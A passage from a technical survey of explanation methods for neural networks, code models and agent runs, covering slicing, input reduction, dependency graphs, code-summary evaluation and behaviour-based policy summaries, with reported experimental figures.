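| B | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −3.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.31 |

The output averages 1.5 and is 4.6 on this input, so Δy is 3.1. NNSlicer discards the smallest contributions first, while their combined influence on the output stays below a threshold θ. C accounts for 0.1 of the 4.6, or about 2 per cent, and adding B would bring the total to about 20 per cent. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the slice keeps A and B and drops C.

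NNSlicer then keeps only the sign of each remaining contribution, because the sizes are not comparable between different kinds of operation. A receives +1 and B receives −1, and NNSlicer continues back from both to the previous layer. Other operations have their own rules; for example, when a neuron outputs the maximum of its inputs, only the input that supplied the maximum receives a contribution.

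C adds 1.6 to the output, more than a third of the total, but the slice omits it because it adds about as much on every input. The slice thus explains why this output differs from the average one. Setting C to zero would change the output a lot, while setting it to its average would change almost nothing, so the choice of replacement value matters here as it does in deletion tests. The signs can also cancel. A neuron that raises one important neuron and lowers another receives +1 and −1, so it can drop out of the slice even if both effects are large.

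Zhang and colleagues tested the slices on three engineering tasks. One was detecting adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They trained a decision tree on 10,000 normal images to predict the network's label from the slice alone, and raised an alarm whenever the tree and the network disagreed. Across 17 kinds of attack, this method caught every adversarial image, with an average precision of 0.83. The test had equal numbers of normal and adversarial images, so the method raised false alarms on about one normal image in five. The best earlier method also caught every adversarial image, but with a precision of 0.67.

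The pruning experiment gives more direct evidence about whether the slices are faithful. The researchers removed the connections that contributed least to a chosen subset of ten image classes. With 55 per cent of the weights removed and no retraining, accuracy on the chosen classes was still around 80 per cent, while accuracy on the other classes fell much further. The retained part is therefore largely sufficient for the classes it is meant to explain, but the experiment doesn't show that the deleted part was irrelevant. The threshold limits the effect of an omission on one neuron for one input, but small effects can add up over many layers, and nothing limits them on other inputs.

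The slices are also slow to compute. Computing the slice for a single image took about 40 seconds on a network with 300,000 parameters and about 550 seconds on one with 11 million. NNSlicer has rules for five operations common in image networks, but not for the attention operation used in transformers. Unlike a list of program lines, a list of neurons means little until someone works out what each neuron responds to.

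### Splitting the range of the inputs

Logic-based methods give a full guarantee about the network, but they can handle only small networks. They produce an abductive explanation, a minimal set of input values that fixes the prediction whatever values the other inputs take within their allowed ranges.

For example, the driving policy brakes at a distance of 4, a speed of 8 and a red light. The algorithm frees one input at a time and checks whether any value could change the action. It can free the battery and then the light, because the margin is −12 even when the light is green. It cannot then free the speed, because a stationary car under a green light would have a margin of 4 and would go. The explanation is the distance and the speed. If the algorithm had checked the speed before the light, the explanation would have been the distance and the red light. Both explanations are correct and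 minimal, and the order of the checks determines which one the reader sees.

For a neural network, a mathematical solver performs each check. Rectifiers, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, make this difficult. Each rectifier adds a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on or off, which doubles the number of possible combinations.

Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, try to reduce this cost with domain slicing, which splits the range of an input in half and solves the problem for each half separately. Despite the name, it removes no part of the program or input. In their example, a rectifier receives −x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. The sum lies between −0.3 and 0.8, so the rectifier may be on or off. In the half where x₂ is at least 0.35, the sum cannot fall below zero, so the solver no longer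 needs the yes-or-no variable. A prediction holds over the whole range if and only if it holds in both halves, so slicing changes the computing time but not the explanation.

The researchers tested networks with 16 neurons per layer on five small datasets, splitting up to three randomly chosen inputs. With two hidden layers, splitting made every case slower. With three, the results were mixed. With four, the total explanation times in seconds were as follows:

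| Dataset | No split | Three inputs split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6,156 | 3,867 | −37% |
| Heart-Statlog | 3,318 | 1,974 | −40% |
| Glass | 218 | 171 | −21% |
| Auto | 387 | 460 | +19% |
| Hepatitis | 463 | 626 | +35% |

Splitting three inputs creates eight smaller problems, which saves time only if each becomes much easier. On the Australian dataset, splitting raised the average share of yes-or-no variables removed from 1 to 23 per cent, but on Auto it removed none. The time saved did not closely follow the share of variables removed. The largest saving was on Heart-Statlog, where under 5 per cent were removed. The largest of these networks had only 64 hidden neurons, so the saving does not make this analysis feasible for modern code models.

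### Cutting the input while the prediction holds

A code model's input is a program, which researchers can shorten without looking inside the network. The usual method is delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt developed to shorten inputs that make software crash. Here the model's prediction takes the place of the crash, and the algorithm removes code as long as the prediction stays the same.

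Suppose a model predicts the name of the driving function from its eight lines, and the prediction requires only lines 3 and 7. (The units are normally tokens, but lines make a shorter example.) The algorithm first tries each half of the code, but neither preserves the prediction. It then tries quarters. No single quarter works, but the prediction survives the removal of lines 1 and 2, and then of lines 5 and 6. Finally, the algorithm tries removing single lines, drops 4 and 8, and stops. The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any one remaining unit would change the prediction. A smaller set might still exist, because removing two units together can preserve a prediction that removing either alone would change.

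Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, applied this to four small networks. Two predicted the name of a Java method from its body, and two looked for misused variables in Python code. In one example, a model correctly named a method onCreate. The original method contained several signs that it belonged to an Android app, including a call that sets up the screen. The reduced version had none of these and was little more than a call to another method named onCreate, but the model still predicted the name with a probability of 0.79.

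The algorithm had to keep some tokens, such as the variables a model had to choose between. It removed an average of 61 to 62 per cent of the other tokens for the naming models and 89 to 94 per cent for the misuse models. Across all models, it removed about as much for wrong predictions (64.8 per cent) as for correct ones (62.9 per cent), so the amount of code a model needs does not indicate whether its answer is right.

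*Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the code left after reduction contains the right evidence. The models classified C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. The researchers reduced each function that a model had correctly classified as vulnerable, then checked, mainly with a conventional analysis tool, whether the vulnerability was still there. In one case, a loop in the original function copied 11 characters into a space for 10. The reduced function no longer copied anything, but the model still classified it as vulnerable.

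Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a model detects. Signal-aware recall counts a detection only if the vulnerability survives in the reduced function. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of detections in which the vulnerability had disappeared. Each range covers three types of network.

| Dataset | Recall (%) | Signal-aware recall (%) | Defect gone (% of detections) |
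|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (synthetic) | 95–100 | 58–63 | 37–39 |
| Juliet (synthetic) | 99–100 | 76–77 | about 23 |
| Functions from GitHub | 55–70 | 46–61 | 13–16 |

The models with almost perfect recall on synthetic code thus lost the defect most often. Three very different networks also succeeded and failed on nearly the same synthetic functions, which suggests that all three had learned the same peculiarities of the datasets. The last column probably understates the problem, because a function that the algorithm could not shorten counts in the model's favour. One network had 534 such functions on Juliet, and the algorithm failed to shorten 476 of them only because they needed Windows files missing from the researchers' Linux machines.

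These results come from small networks trained for one task, and they don't measure how often a current language model would make the same mistake. The technique also works on language models, since it needs only the model's outputs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses delta debugging to shorten the worked examples in a language model's prompt. Long outputs make the technique harder to apply, because someone must first decide which differences between two answers count as a change.

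Running time is another obstacle, since the algorithm queries the model again after each cut. Rabin and colleagues needed an average of 106 seconds per method for one naming model. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022), which proposes a rival technique, puts the time for 10,000 functions at hundreds of hours with their algorithm and two minutes with its own.

The main objection is that the fragments are unnatural. Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm often leaves programs almost unrecognizable. A network's answer on such input may reveal little about how it treats ordinary code. Suneja and colleagues reduce this problem by allowing only code that compiles and contains no new vulnerability. With these restrictions, they removed 39 to 46 per cent of the code on average. But code that compiles can still be strange, as in the copying example, whose reduced version contained an empty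 loop with no end condition.

Even a natural-looking fragment would show only that the model can make the same prediction without the rest of the code. Either the faulty line or a suspicious variable name might be enough for a model to detect a vulnerability. If the algorithm cuts the line first, the name remains, and the model appears to have ignored the defect. Everything outside a sound program slice is irrelevant to the result, but code outside a reduced input may well have influenced the prediction on the original. A more direct test would be to repair the defect, leave everything else in place, and check whether the model still classifies the function as vulnerable.

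The finding about false evidence partly holds despite this objection, because a model that flags a vulnerability in a valid program without one is wrong, whatever it predicted for the original. *Data-Driven AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (2021) adapts the method to improve models by generating extra training examples. It simplifies programs while preserving whether they are actually vulnerable, whereas the earlier work preserved the model's prediction.

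### Tracing dependencies in an agent's run

A language-model agent's run resembles the execution of a program, and a reader may want to know which earlier steps led to a wrong result. The record gives the order of the steps but usually not what each one relied on. Suppose a coding agent works on the driving policy as follows:

| Step | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 | Opens sensor.md, which says that the light sensor reports "RED" in capitals |
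| 2 | Opens policy.py |
| 3 | Changes "red" to "RED" on line 4 of policy.py |
| 4 | Runs the tests |

Step 3 made sense only because of step 1, but the two steps touched different files.

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) represents an agent run as a graph with two kinds of edge. Execution edges come directly from the record and show which agent acted and in what order. Dependency edges show which steps or resources a step relied on, and each is graded by the evidence for it. An observed edge rests on an access visible in the record, such as an edit to a named file. A declared edge comes from extra logging, such as a test runner's list of the files it loaded. An inferred edge rests only on a stated assumption, the weakest being that each step used every earlier step.

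In file-editing runs, GRADE links each access to the most recent earlier access to the same file, so it connects step 3 to step 2 and misses the dependence on step 1. Assuming that each step depends on all earlier steps would include step 1, but also every irrelevant file the agent had opened. Dense networks have the same problem, and it arises here because a transformer can draw on any part of the transcript when it writes its next command. Under this assumption, a run of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 dependencies, and a backward slice from any step contains everything before it.

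Zhao tested whether the dependency graph helps predict which runs fail, using six collections of runs, all with observed edges. The baseline used only a run's size, measured by its numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Zhao then added four features of the graph, including its density and the length of its longest chain. The scores below give the probability that the model rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance. The "rewired" graphs keep the number of earlier steps that each step depends on but change which steps they are.

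| Runs | Size only | Size and observed graph | Size and rewired graph | Size and full-history graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.618 |
| SWE-agent | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.595 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.828 |
| OpenHands | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| tau2-bench | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| Web navigation | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.754 |

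The observed graph improved prediction on three collections, but mostly for reasons unrelated to which step depended on which. Zhao had predicted that the observed graph would beat the rewired graph, but after correction for multiple tests, it did so on none of the six collections. On SWE-Gym, the full-history graph scored highest even though it contains no information about the run except its length. The observed graph's gain of 0.142 on SWE-Gym vanished once the baseline included two more functions of the number of steps.

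When Zhao trained on five collections and tested on the sixth, predictions from the graph features stayed above chance every time, while predictions from run size fell below chance twice. But this advantage depended on the type of prediction model, and the observed graph's largest lead over the rewired one reversed when the training data contained no tasks of the same family.

Two of the four features cannot change under the rewiring, so the comparison had limited power to detect a difference. More importantly, the negative result concerns only predicting failure from the overall shape of a graph, which is a different task from finding the step that caused a particular error. Zhao's experiments don't measure whether a backward search from a wrong result reaches the responsible step, and no large collection of runs has verified labels for what each step relied on.

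Even a correctly identified dependency may not justify a decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording agent runs, distinguishes what influenced a decision from the evidence that supports it. If sensor.md were out of date, it would still explain why the agent changed line 4, but it would not show that the change was right. None of the benchmarks catalogued in the survey tests the whole chain from recorded steps to supported conclusions.

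An observed edge shows only that two steps touched the same resource. Zhao describes another system from 2026, EDGE, which distinguishes edges only observed in the record from edges confirmed by intervention. For the coding agent, an intervention would mean changing the text of sensor.md in the transcript and rerunning the agent from step 3. Because language models often choose their words partly at random, one rerun would not be enough. If the agent writes "RED" about equally often with and without the original text, the edit did not depend on that file.

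## Natural-language summaries of code

A slice or dependency graph narrows down where to look, but the reader still has to work out what the remaining steps do. A summary of code describes this in ordinary sentences. This saves the reader a good deal of work when the summary is true, but a reader given a false summary may never look at the lines that would reveal the error.

The driving policy does not always brake at red lights. At a distance of 50 and a speed of 2, the margin is still 41 under a red light and the car goes. The summary "it brakes at red lights" would therefore be false, although it is plausible because cars ought to do so.

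### Purpose, behaviour and reasons

A summary can describe the code's intended purpose, its actual behaviour, or the author's reasons for writing it that way. "It brakes at red lights" may correctly describe the driving policy's purpose, but the code actually requires five more units of distance at a red light. The author's reason for choosing 5 may have been a traffic rule, a test drive or a guess.

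These claims need different evidence. Running the code is enough to check a claim about behaviour, at least for the inputs tried. Checking a claim about purpose requires a specification, or a person who knows what the code should do. The reasons for a choice often don't appear in the code, so a language model that sees only the eight lines can only guess why the number is 5.

Mixing up purpose and behaviour does the most damage when the two differ, because then the code has a bug. A reviewer who reads that the policy brakes at red lights will probably not examine line 5.

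### Overlap with a reference text

Researchers have traditionally scored a summary by comparing it with one that a developer wrote. BLEU, for example, counts the short sequences of words that the two texts share. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

Neither score depends on what the code does. Suppose the reference summary for the driving policy under a green light is "brakes when the distance is less than twice the speed". A summary that replaces "less" with "more" matches every other word but means the opposite. "Stops if the gap ahead is too short for how fast the car is going" is a fair description but shares almost no words with the reference. The reference may also be wrong or out of date.

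*ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely BLEU and ROUGE-L scores follow human judgements of whether a summary is true to the code. BLEU's correlation with those judgements was 0.017 for Python and 0.068 for Java, and ROUGE-L's was 0.037 for Python and 0.172 for Java, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none. The researchers had a language model put at least one deliberate error into every summary, so these figures measure how well the scores separate slightly wrong summaries from very wrong ones.

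### Changing the code and summarising again

A summary that describes a program's behaviour should change when the behaviour changes. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's summaries do this. They had the model explain a program in plain English, made one small change that altered what the program does, and asked for a new explanation in a fresh session. Each change deleted, repeated or moved a statement, or altered a constant or an operator such as "<". The model passed if a human rater could identify the change by comparing the two explanations.

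They made 624 evaluations on 62 programs. GPT-4 largely wrote 12 of the programs, which the researchers then edited, and people wrote the other 50 as solutions to programming problems.

| Programs | Model | Changed versions | Change visible in the summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single functions | GPT-4 | 81 | 76.5 |
| Single classes | GPT-4 | 81 | 33.3 |
| Several classes | GPT-4 | 81 | 28.4 |
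| Several classes, multithreaded | GPT-4 | 81 | 17.3 |
| Human-written | GPT-4 | 150 | 49.3 |
| Human-written | GPT-5.2 | 150 | 85.3 |

Multithreaded programs run several sequences of steps at once, which makes them hard for people to follow too. Program length also mattered. In the first 324 cases, the median length was 60 lines when the change was visible and 116 when it was not. The kind of change and its position in the program made no significant difference. Each of the first four rows covers only three programs, so the exact percentages might differ with other examples.

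Some of GPT-4's summaries were false. After the researchers changed a method to return the last element of a heap instead of the smallest, the summary still read "This method returns the smallest element in the heap". When they deleted the line that advances an index in a sorting algorithm, the summary still included that step. Another altered program printed the contents of customers' shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet:", and GPT-4 described the output as wallet balances. In each case, the model seems to have matched the code to a familiar pattern and described how such code normally works.

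In other failures, the summary was true but left out what had changed. When a search function lost its return value, for example, the summaries before and after the change both described the search and did not mention the return value. Reversing the comparison on line 6 of the driving policy, so that the car braked only when it had room to spare, could produce either kind of failure. The summary "It brakes when the car is too close" would become false, while "it decides whether to brake from the distance, the speed and the light" would be true of both versions. Khatib and colleagues describe both kinds of failure but count them together.

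The fall from 76.5 to 17.3 per cent is therefore hard to interpret. Explanations of longer programs have to leave out more detail, so GPT-4 may have omitted the altered line more often without making more false statements. Neither a vague summary nor a false one reveals the change, but a vague one gives the reader a reason to go back to the code.

GPT-5.2 missed 22 of the 150 changes to the human-written programs. In more than 48 per cent of the cases it caught, it also described the altered code as a mistake, using words such as "bug" or "incorrect". Such a summary distinguishes what the code is meant to do from what it does. But in many cases both models mentioned the change and presented it as intended. The human-written programs are mostly single functions that follow standard algorithms, where a deviation is relatively easy to notice. GPT-5.2 was not tested on the multithreaded programs,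 so the low score there applies only to GPT-4.

### Rebuilding the code from its summary

Comparing summaries by hand is slow. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, automate the check by turning the summary back into code. A language model receives the summary, the function's name and parameters, and any import statements, and writes a new function. A fuzzer, which is a program that generates test inputs, then supplies inputs for both versions. The correctness score is the share of inputs on which they give the same output:

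$$C(x,s) = \frac{|\{t \in T : x(t) = \hat{x}(t)\}|}{|T|}$$

where x is the original function, s is the summary, x̂ is the rebuilt function and T is the set of inputs. If the summary of the driving policy were "it brakes at red lights", the rebuilt function would brake at a distance of 50 and a speed of 2 under a red light. The original goes, so this input would lower the score.

To validate the score, Dristi and Dwyer each judged 100 pairs of summaries and kept the 84 pairs where they agreed on which summary was more correct. SONAR gave the preferred summary a higher score in 96 per cent of these pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored the summaries directly without running any code, did so in 51 and 60 per cent. Ties count as disagreement with the judges, so the two models may have scored many pairs equally rather than preferring the wrong summary. The pairs left out because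 the judges disagreed were presumably the hardest.

SONAR's score also correlated with how useful a summary was to other language models. Its correlation with success was 0.41 when a model had to translate the function into Java from the summary alone, and 0.59 when it had to write a faster version. BLEU's correlations were −0.09 and 0.07. Some of this advantage was to be expected, because both tasks consist of writing code from a summary, which is also how SONAR computes its score. SONAR's correlation was also 0.41 for writing tests, a less similar task.

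SONAR penalises omissions as well as false statements. If a summary says that a red light increases the required distance but leaves out the number 5, the model that rebuilds the function has to guess it. A low score can therefore mean that the summary is wrong or merely coarse, as in the mutation study, or that the rebuilding model made a mistake.

A high score can be misleading too. The rebuilding model is given the function's name, so it might write a correct merge sort for a function called merge_sort even if the summary were useless. A summary that omits the light will also score close to 1 if few of the inputs contain the word "red".

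Dristi and Dwyer measure abstraction separately, by having three models write three versions each and checking how much the nine versions differ. Abstract summaries, which leave the implementation open, helped models find equivalent functions in another language. They were worse for writing tests (correlation −0.21), so they are a poor basis for checking details.

### Checking one sentence at a time

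Bae and colleagues' method, ReFEree, checks only what a summary asserts. It splits the summary into sentences and has a language model check each one for four kinds of error: wrong names, wrong data types, wrong accounts of what the code does, and content that is unsupported by the code or irrelevant to it. Since summaries often describe functions defined elsewhere in the project, a conventional program analysis first collects those definitions for the model. Each check yields 1 if it finds no error and 0 otherwise, and the summary's score is the average over all sentences and error types.

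The researchers derived the criteria from 300 summaries of real functions written by three language models. Incorrect descriptions of what the code does made up 35 per cent of the errors. Unsupported or irrelevant content made up 33 per cent, including claims about purpose that nobody can verify from the code. If a summary added that the driving policy was meant for city traffic, ReFEree should mark the sentence as an error even if it was true.

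The table gives the average correlation of several methods with human judgement, on the same benchmark as the BLEU figures. G-Eval uses a language model to rate the summary as a whole.

| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.017 | 0.068 |
| G-Eval | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| ReFEree without definitions from elsewhere | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| ReFEree | 0.459 | 0.480 |

For Python, nearly all of ReFEree's advantage over G-Eval came from the additional definitions. Splitting the text into sentences contributed little to it, but does show the reader which sentence to distrust. The verdicts on individual sentences matched the human labels in about 93 per cent of cases. If most sentences pass most checks, though, a checker could reach a high percentage while missing many real errors.

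A summary can score well overall despite a serious error. If "it brakes at red lights" appears between two true sentences about the inputs and outputs, the summary fails one of 12 checks and scores 0.92. Adding more true sentences would raise the score. Bae and colleagues intended omissions not to lower the score, so a summary that only listed the policy's four inputs would score 1. ReFEree and SONAR are therefore complementary, since a summary that passes both is unlikely to be badly wrong or to omit much that matters.

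### Scoring a policy by how well models can explain it

SONAR takes the code as given and judges the summary. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, had earlier used a similar procedure to judge the code. Researchers often describe programmatic policies as interpretable without testing whether anyone can understand them. The LINT score is meant as an inexpensive test. One language model explains the program in plain language, another rebuilds the program from the explanation, and a measure B compares how the two programs behave. For a set Π of n programs,

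$$\text{LINT}(\Pi, B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi} B(\pi, \text{rebuild}(\text{explain}(\pi)))$$

The explaining model must not go through the code line by line or use programming jargon, and another model checks for jargon. Without these rules, even a neural network could get a perfect score, because the explanation could list its weights. The rebuilding model makes five attempts, and the best one counts.

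Bashir and colleagues tested the score by making programs harder to read without changing what they do. They used GPT-4 throughout. For ten standard tasks in C, such as computing factorials, GPT-4 rebuilt every plainly written program but none of the deliberately unreadable ones, which had won a contest for obscure code.

They then studied policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and command units. An algorithm produced 20 of the policies and people wrote another 10. The researchers added useless lines to each program, with more at level 2 than at level 1. The table shows how often the original and rebuilt policies chose the same action and how often they had the same result against ten opponents.

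| Useless lines | Algorithm's policies: same action | Same result | Human policies: same action | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.945 | 0.840 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Level 1 | 0.866 | 0.705 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Level 2 | 0.732 | 0.490 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

For comparison, two different policies from the algorithm's set chose the same action 73 per cent of the time, so at level 2 the rebuilt policies matched the originals no better than another policy picked arbitrarily from the set would have.

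The same pair of models produced all of these scores, so the decline must come from the programs. This supports using LINT to compare programs, as long as the models stay the same. An individual score is harder to interpret because it also depends on the models' abilities. A stronger pair might ignore the useless lines and produce the same high score for all three versions, although a person would still find the longer ones tiresome to read. For the C programs, the explaining model may only have had to recognise a textbook task, and the rebuilding model could then have written the rest from memory.

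The MicroRTS policies were less open to this, since GPT-4 did poorly when asked to write a good policy from only a description of the map. But the two models also shared knowledge that a reader might lack. In one explanation, units that cannot train workers "remain idle" as guards, but both the original program and the rebuilt one order them to attack any enemy in range. Both models had received a description of the programming language, which may have helped the second model infer this order. A person with only the explanation would probably have assumed that the units do nothing.

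Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that a model may contain more knowledge of strategy games than the people who are supposed to learn from the program. They didn't test the LINT score against human readers, and they regard user studies as the gold standard. They advise against training a system to maximise LINT, because the explaining model might then learn to pass on the code in a form that people can't follow.

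### Misleading and missing names

Much of what makes a program easy to explain is its names, which have no effect on what it does. Renaming margin to fuel_left throughout the driving policy would leave every action the same, but a careless reader might conclude that the car brakes when it runs out of fuel.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced meaningful names in code with uninformative or misleading ones and had GPT-4o grade the resulting summaries out of 100. When the code was a whole class, the score for GPT-4o's own summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o correctly described one program as a game of Minesweeper when the code had its original names, but without them it described updates to a grid line by line. For solutions to competitive programming problems, where names are often single letters anyway, GPT-4o's score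 fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

A line-by-line summary of the Minesweeper program may describe its behaviour accurately. It lost points at least partly because the grading gives credit for understanding the program's purpose, and much of the evidence for that purpose was in the original names. A person given the same renamed code might do no better. The drop in scores therefore shows how much the models relied on names, but not that they were wrong to do so.

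Misleading names provide a clearer test. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in each function with names from an unrelated one. A model then had to choose between a description that fitted the code and one that fitted the borrowed names. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Borrowed names |
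|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |
| LLaMA3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |

Neutral names such as var0 made almost no difference to the last three models, so the code contained enough evidence to choose correctly. With borrowed names, the same models followed the names instead of the code in about a quarter of cases. When they wrote their own summaries, the wording also shifted partway towards the function that had supplied the names. The measure was textual similarity, which is weak evidence of whether a summary is correct but does show which function's vocabulary it uses.

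The effect of renaming depends on the question. When Shen and colleagues asked for a variable's data type and the surrounding code determined it, renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and sometimes raised it. The models they tested are all several generations old. People also tend to misread code confidently when its names are misleading, and *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) examines whether newer reasoning models do the same. It attributes the instability it finds to the names rather than the structure of the code.

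### Explaining failures with slices

Misleading names don't affect a slice, so a slice might direct a language model towards the lines that matter. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested this on explanations of why a program failed a test.

One study translated 12 known bugs from Java projects into Python, partly so that the models could not rely on memorised answers. The eight pieces of context for each bug were the code, the failing test, the error message, the code's documentation, the block of code around the error, an approximate dynamic backward slice, a forward slice, and the union of the two slices. Three language models then wrote explanations from each piece alone, from every pair and every group of three, and from all eight together, which makes 93 combinations.

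Each explanation received up to six points. A language model judged whether the explanation identified the problem, gave a clear causal chain, suggested a useful next step and was brief. A formula measured readability. The last point, for grounding, required at least two references to specific lines or functions.

Twelve people with a background in software engineering rated 24 of the explanations to check the judging models. The models' ratings matched individual human ratings in 86 per cent of cases on identifying the problem and 74 per cent on the causal chain, but only 58 per cent on brevity.

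Slices alone raised scores mainly by improving grounding. This is weak evidence of understanding, because an explanation can cite two real lines and be wrong about both. The slices also included line numbers, which made lines easy to cite.

The effect of combining pieces of context depended on the model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, adding the code to another piece of context raised the score by about 1.18 points, and adding the test raised it by 0.97. For Grok-4.1-fast, the code and the test also helped, and the union of slices added about 0.47. Slices helped gpt-5-mini most, but it scored only 1.36 points even with all eight pieces. Documentation lowered DeepSeek's scores. Porbeck and colleagues suggest that it adds noise. It may also be a poor guide to code that has just failed, because it describes what the code should do.

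Better explanations were associated with more successful repairs. When DeepSeek received three pieces of context and one of its own explanations, it fixed the failing test in 89 per cent of attempts with explanations in the highest-scoring quarter and 34 per cent with those in the lowest, compared with 50 per cent without any explanation. However, easy bugs may have led to both good explanations and successful repairs, which is difficult to rule out with only 12 bugs. The repairing model also saw the same context as the explaining model, so it could have found the fault without using the explanation.

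None of these measures shows that slices made the explanations more faithful to the cause of the failure. A slice can even omit the cause. When the light sensor reported "RED" in capitals, the dynamic slice left out the faulty comparison, so a model given only that slice would have to explain the failure without the line responsible for it. If the model did blame the comparison, a researcher could test that explanation by changing line 4 to accept capitals, rerunning the policy at a distance of 8 and a speed of 2, and checking whether the car brakes.

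## Summaries of a policy written from its behaviour

If the driving policy were a neural network, there would be no readable code to summarise, but an observer could still watch the car and describe what it does. Saulières calls such methods model-agnostic because they treat the agent as a black box. They work for any policy, but anything in the summary that goes beyond the recorded behaviour is an inference.

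### Actions, policies and reasons

An observer can describe one action ("it braked at the junction") or the whole policy ("it brakes when the gap ahead is too short"). Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that explanations of single decisions are not enough for a supervisor to decide whether to trust an agent, because they leave out what it will do next. They instead represent the policy as a graph, in which each node is a group of states that the policy treats alike and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. A reader can use the graph to predict a sequence of actions or notice a loop. Describing the whole policy is riskier than describing one action, because the description covers situations that nobody has observed.

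A summary written from a recording of a driving policy can include reasons for what the car did. Anyone with the recording can check that the car braked at a red light. The claim that it braked because the light was red implies that it would have kept going if the light had been green, and the recording doesn't show that case.

### Conditions from recorded states

In 2017, Hayes and Shah published a method that lets a robot answer questions such as "When will you brake?" An operator names the variables that matter and turns them into yes-or-no conditions. The method collects the recorded states in which the robot took the action and shortens the list with a logical procedure. For example, if the car braked at short distances under both red and green lights, the answer leaves out the light.

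Suppose the driving policy's conditions are a distance below 15, a speed above 5 and a red light. With enough recordings, the car will have braked in every combination except long distance with low speed, so the answer about braking is "I brake when the distance is short or the speed is high". But the car will also have kept going in every combination except short distance, high speed and a red light, so the answer to "When will you go?" is "when the distance is long, the speed is low or the light is not red". Each answer correctly lists conditions under which the action sometimes occurs. At a short distance and a low speed, both answers apply, and the reader can't tell what the car will do.

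Without the condition on distance, both actions would occur in every remaining combination, and the method would produce no summary. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, had this problem on two of their four test tasks, one of which was balancing a pole on a cart. Their own method groups similar states, keeps the most frequent ones, and allows more than two levels for each variable. For a controller that tilts mobile-phone antennas, it lists combinations of signal measurements that precede an upward tilt, with the frequency of each. It uses fixed templates to write the sentences. When the researchers had three language models write from the data instead, the models left out some of the information.

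### Rationalisations

Explanations built from templates sound stiff, unlike a person explaining a decision. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, wanted explanations that read as if a human had performed the behaviour. They recorded people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game about getting a frog across a busy road, and trained a translation network to turn a game state and an action into the kind of sentence a player would say. People found these explanations more satisfying than the alternatives.

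Those sentences depend on what the players said, and nothing in the training ties them to the computation that chose the action. Suppose an agent waits at the kerb because of some quirk in its weights. The translation network may still produce "I'm waiting for a gap in the traffic", because players said that in similar positions. It would produce the same sentence for any other agent that waited there. Rationalisations are designed to be plausible rather than faithful. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), a later paper on the technique, defines a rationale as a justification based on how a human would think, which need not reveal the agent's true decision process.

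### How SySLLM writes a summary

Language models can describe behaviour without a collection of human commentary. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2025) presents SySLLM, which summarises a whole policy from recordings of its behaviour.

The agent first plays 50 episodes. At each step, hand-written rules turn the observation into a caption that lists the visible objects and their distances, and the action into a phrase such as "turn left". A log records the captions and phrases, along with the total reward so far. GPT-4 Turbo then receives the whole log in one prompt, with a description of the task and instructions to look for recurring patterns, differences between episodes, randomness and the agent's field of vision.

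The model writes ten summaries. Another model converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. SySLLM averages the ten embeddings and selects the summary whose embedding is fifth closest to the average. According to Admoni and colleagues, the closest summaries tend to be general and the most distant ones tend to focus on details, so the fifth is a compromise. This procedure doesn't check the summaries against the log. If most of the ten share an error, the selected one probably has it too.

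The researchers tested seven agents in five small grid environments. Three of them had to find a key and unlock a door. One had a wide view, one saw only a 3 × 3 area, and one acted at random. The other four each had a different task, such as avoiding moving balls or getting past lava. Two more agents played Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Crafter logs are long, so the model summarised five episodes separately and then combined the summaries.

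### Comparison with experts

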